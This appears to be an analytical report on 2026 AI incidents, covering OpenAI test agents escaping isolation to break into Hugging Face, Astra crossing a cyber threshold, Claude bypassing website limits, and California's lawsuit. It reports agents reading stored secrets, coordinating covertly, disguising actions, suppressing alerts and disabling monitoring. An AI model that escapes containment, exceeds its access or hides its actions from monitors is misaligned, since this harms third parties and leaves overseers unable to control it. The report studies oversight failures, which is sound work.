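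Responders learned more from the second alert and did more about it, but they repaired only the weaknesses they had found. In Dewar's terms, these repairs were shaping actions, and OpenAI had no adequate hedge in case the isolation failed in some other way. It failed in another way at 00:06 UTC on July 8, within about a day of the tests resuming.

OpenAI mentions no condition that the rebuilt environment had to meet before the tests could restart. A condition like those in the coding agent's record might have been a trial in which staff watched a few agents try to get out. A trial that small could still have missed the new route, because the company was about to launch tens of thousands of agents, some of which would look for a way out.

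Hugging Face's security team and software, not OpenAI, detected and stopped the break-in, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public account, on July 21. The alert that OpenAI acted on came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after the break-in had ended, when agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys and login credentials.

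OpenAI's first account said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did so on July 19, but the account did not mention the alerts of June 27 and July 5, so readers could not tell that staff had seen warning signs more than three weeks earlier. OpenAI disclosed both alerts in its technical report in late August.

Stopping an AI system depends on seven claims, and the first, that the developer knows about every running copy, proved false during the shutdown. Two days after staff had reported everything shut down, OpenAI stopped "all training and inference" related to the main research model and others derived from it. OpenAI does not explain why any of this was still running. The version that staff found on July 29 was handling little traffic, which may be why they had missed it. A comparison with hardware records might have revealed it sooner.

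The incident itself led to these decisions, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a written rule called for stopping earlier. Outsiders played a smaller part. Hugging Face's public disclosure on July 16 prompted OpenAI to contact the company, whose staff later helped confirm the connection, but OpenAI found the evidence through its own alert.

### What changed, and the claim of a day's warning

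Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research use of its frontier models wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. The Next Web reports that on August 18, OpenAI's safety lead Mia Glaese said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

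After the assumption failed, OpenAI began writing escalation rules that are the start of an assumption record. The rules include unauthorised coordination between agents, so they come close to covering the decision of June 27. They will also specify who may approve restarting an activity, which would cover the restart of July 7.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Some of the methods were in development before the incident, but in September OpenAI wrote that it had paused training afterward to strengthen isolation and monitoring. The incident probably determined when the changes came and how much work stopped for them.

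OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in, which began early on July 11. If so, it would have paged staff by early on July 10, about nine days before the alert that finally led them to stop the tests. This is plausible because the agents were often frank in their written reasoning. When one found the shared messages, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

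However, OpenAI had already received alerts 14 days and six days before the break-in. Another alert would have prevented the break-in only if staff had responded differently. OpenAI's 30-minute rule on pausing makes a different response more likely, but staff could still disagree about what counts as a false alarm. The June 27 alert was accurate, but responders let the test continue because they could explain where the activity came from. Staff could make the same mistake under the new rule by treating an alert they can explain as a false alarm.

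OpenAI's claim also leaves out how many false alerts the system would have raised that week, with tens of thousands of agents running.

METR did not check the claim. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but the company's response and planned fixes were outside the agreed scope, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. An outside investigator could test this by running the new monitors on the disguised transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that would also assess whether a developer's planned countermeasures address the causes of an incident.

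When the agent reached an outside chatbot on September 20, the alert came quickly, which supports the company's claim about detection. The stop took two and a half hours. With more than a day's warning, that would still have left time to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, if someone had decided to stop.

### Astra reaches a written threshold

The Hugging Face tests had no published stopping rule, but OpenAI did have one for models with extreme hacking ability. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level:

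- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Journalists described the resulting obligation differently. Fortune reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pause development at this threshold to work out further protections, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's actions fit the second description better, because it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

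The next steps came quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that Astra may be Critical and pauses part of the work on it. |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it will revise the framework. |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its large training run, which is for future versions of Astra. |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release. |

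OpenAI later released the model.

On one reading, the record constrained OpenAI. The company acted once it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof, and announced its decision the next day. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so the delay was not simply a response to misbehavior by that model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, which suggests that the government did not order the delay.

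Following the rule was also expensive. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, but it initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says the new safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

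On the other reading, OpenAI changed the rule when following it became a burden. Eleven days after invoking the framework, the company announced that it would rewrite it. Astra was judged safe enough to release less than four weeks after the first warning. If "Critical" meant that development had to pause, the pause should have been strictest on September 1, when OpenAI confirmed the rating, but by then the company had already restarted its largest run.

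OpenAI, however, judged Astra under its existing framework and did not weaken the written rule to release it. The revisions it described in August would add safeguards during training. Releasing a Critical model is also consistent with a rule that requires strong protections first. The weakness was that OpenAI decided for itself whether the protections were strong enough, without first publishing a measurable standard.

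After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but as with shutdown drills, a clean record is stronger evidence when there are more tests. A stricter framework would have set the number of tests and the acceptable rate of attempted attacks before anyone saw the results. It would also have had to account for the possibility that Astra recognised the tests.

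Of the decisions in 2026, the partial pause on Astra is the best evidence that a prior record changed what an AI company did. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to act on a particular date, before Astra had caused any known harm. But the Hugging Face incident had made the company cautious less than three weeks earlier, and it is hard to separate the framework's effect from the incident's. OpenAI has not said exactly when its two-week training pause began, so part of it may have come before August 7. The pause would have been a much better test of whether the framework could stop work by itself if Astra had crossed the threshold when there had been no recent incident.

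### Anthropic takes its tests off the live internet

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around the sites' restrictions, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Some of this happened in tests and some while staff were using the model. The sites included government ones, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

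In the cases disclosed in October, Claude could use live websites, and Anthropic relied on the assumption that it would respect their limits, which failed. The break-ins that Anthropic had found in July resulted from a different error, a mistaken belief about isolation.

Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. This is stronger than retraining the model or adding a warning to its instructions, because the tests no longer depend on Claude's restraint on real websites. The suspension works only if Anthropic can keep the tests offline, an assumption that failed in the earlier incidents. It also covers only evaluations, so staff who use Claude on the web for their own work still depend on the model's restraint and on monitoring, which Anthropic plans to improve.

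The suspension may make the tests less informative, because Anthropic must now rely more on the assumption that Claude behaves the same way on imitation websites as on real ones. Anthropic could check this assumption by replaying the incidents on copies of the websites to see whether Claude makes the same mistakes.

Claude's behaviour seems to have prompted the suspension, which no published Anthropic rule appears to have required. California was already investigating OpenAI over a similar problem, which may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose its own, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Outsiders had a clearer effect in 2025, when METR's questions led Anthropic to revise its risk report.

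### Whether California's lawsuit discourages written records

State officials put pressure on OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition calling for more openness (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. Bonta already had some leverage over the company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI had made binding security commitments in a 2025 agreement that cleared its restructuring.

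Bonta sued on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

The lawsuit came too late to explain what OpenAI did between July and September. The company had also promised a technical report by late July, before California opened its investigation. But the suit could affect what OpenAI and its competitors write down from now on.

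Lawyers at these companies could see several reasons to write less. One is that a state suing a company can quote what the company has published. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

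Assumption records could be even more useful to an opponent in court. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". An honest record is evidence of what a company foresaw. The coding agent's record, for example, lists the possibility that a team could run copies on rented machines as an open problem. If one of those copies later harmed someone, the entry would show that the developer knew of the danger and started the trial anyway.

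A company can also keep its records but restrict who sees them. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident with outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them. This arrangement is common, and OpenAI has not said why it chose it, but US law can keep work done for legal advice confidential. That may protect a company in court, but an engineer deciding whether to stop a test can't use an assumption that only lawyers can read.

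Outside investigators feel a related pressure. METR writes that when it was working on its report about the incident, months before California sued, it was conscious that the report might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after serious incidents. It says this affected some of its judgements during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

Failing to disclose incidents also carries legal risks. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 cases of losing control of its agents in tests, while admitting to more than 80 in its dealings with investigators. The two counts may use different definitions. Even so, the state argues in part that OpenAI told the public too little. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling investigations.

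A company could avoid such a gap by disclosing more incidents or by recording fewer. Recording fewer is risky because computer logs and staff messages would still exist, and investigators could demand them. Without a record of what it checked, the company would also struggle to show that it had been careful, and it would lose the information it needs to prevent the next incident.

The penalties in the complaint are unlikely to be the deciding factor. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting a violation for every misled customer could produce a far larger sum. The court orders and the loss of profits could also cost OpenAI much more.

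OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its detailed technical and independent reports as part of its response. If the court treats those reports mainly as admissions, other developers' lawyers will have a strong argument for publishing less. That argument will be weaker if the reports help show that OpenAI responded responsibly.

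Little evidence yet shows what companies will do. OpenAI published its document on managing frontier risk two days after California sued, but the company had probably written most of it before the lawsuit. The next serious incident will provide better evidence, because outsiders can see whether the company again publishes the times of its alerts and the advice its staff gave.

For now, the lawsuit gives companies more reason to remove awkward details from what they publish than to stop keeping records. The entries most at risk of being left out of those records are known dangers that nobody has fixed, which staff most need to see. Courts and regulators could protect these entries by treating a missing record as worse than an honest one that states an open problem, who is responsible for fixing it and by when. A company that missed the deadline and carried on would still be held responsible.
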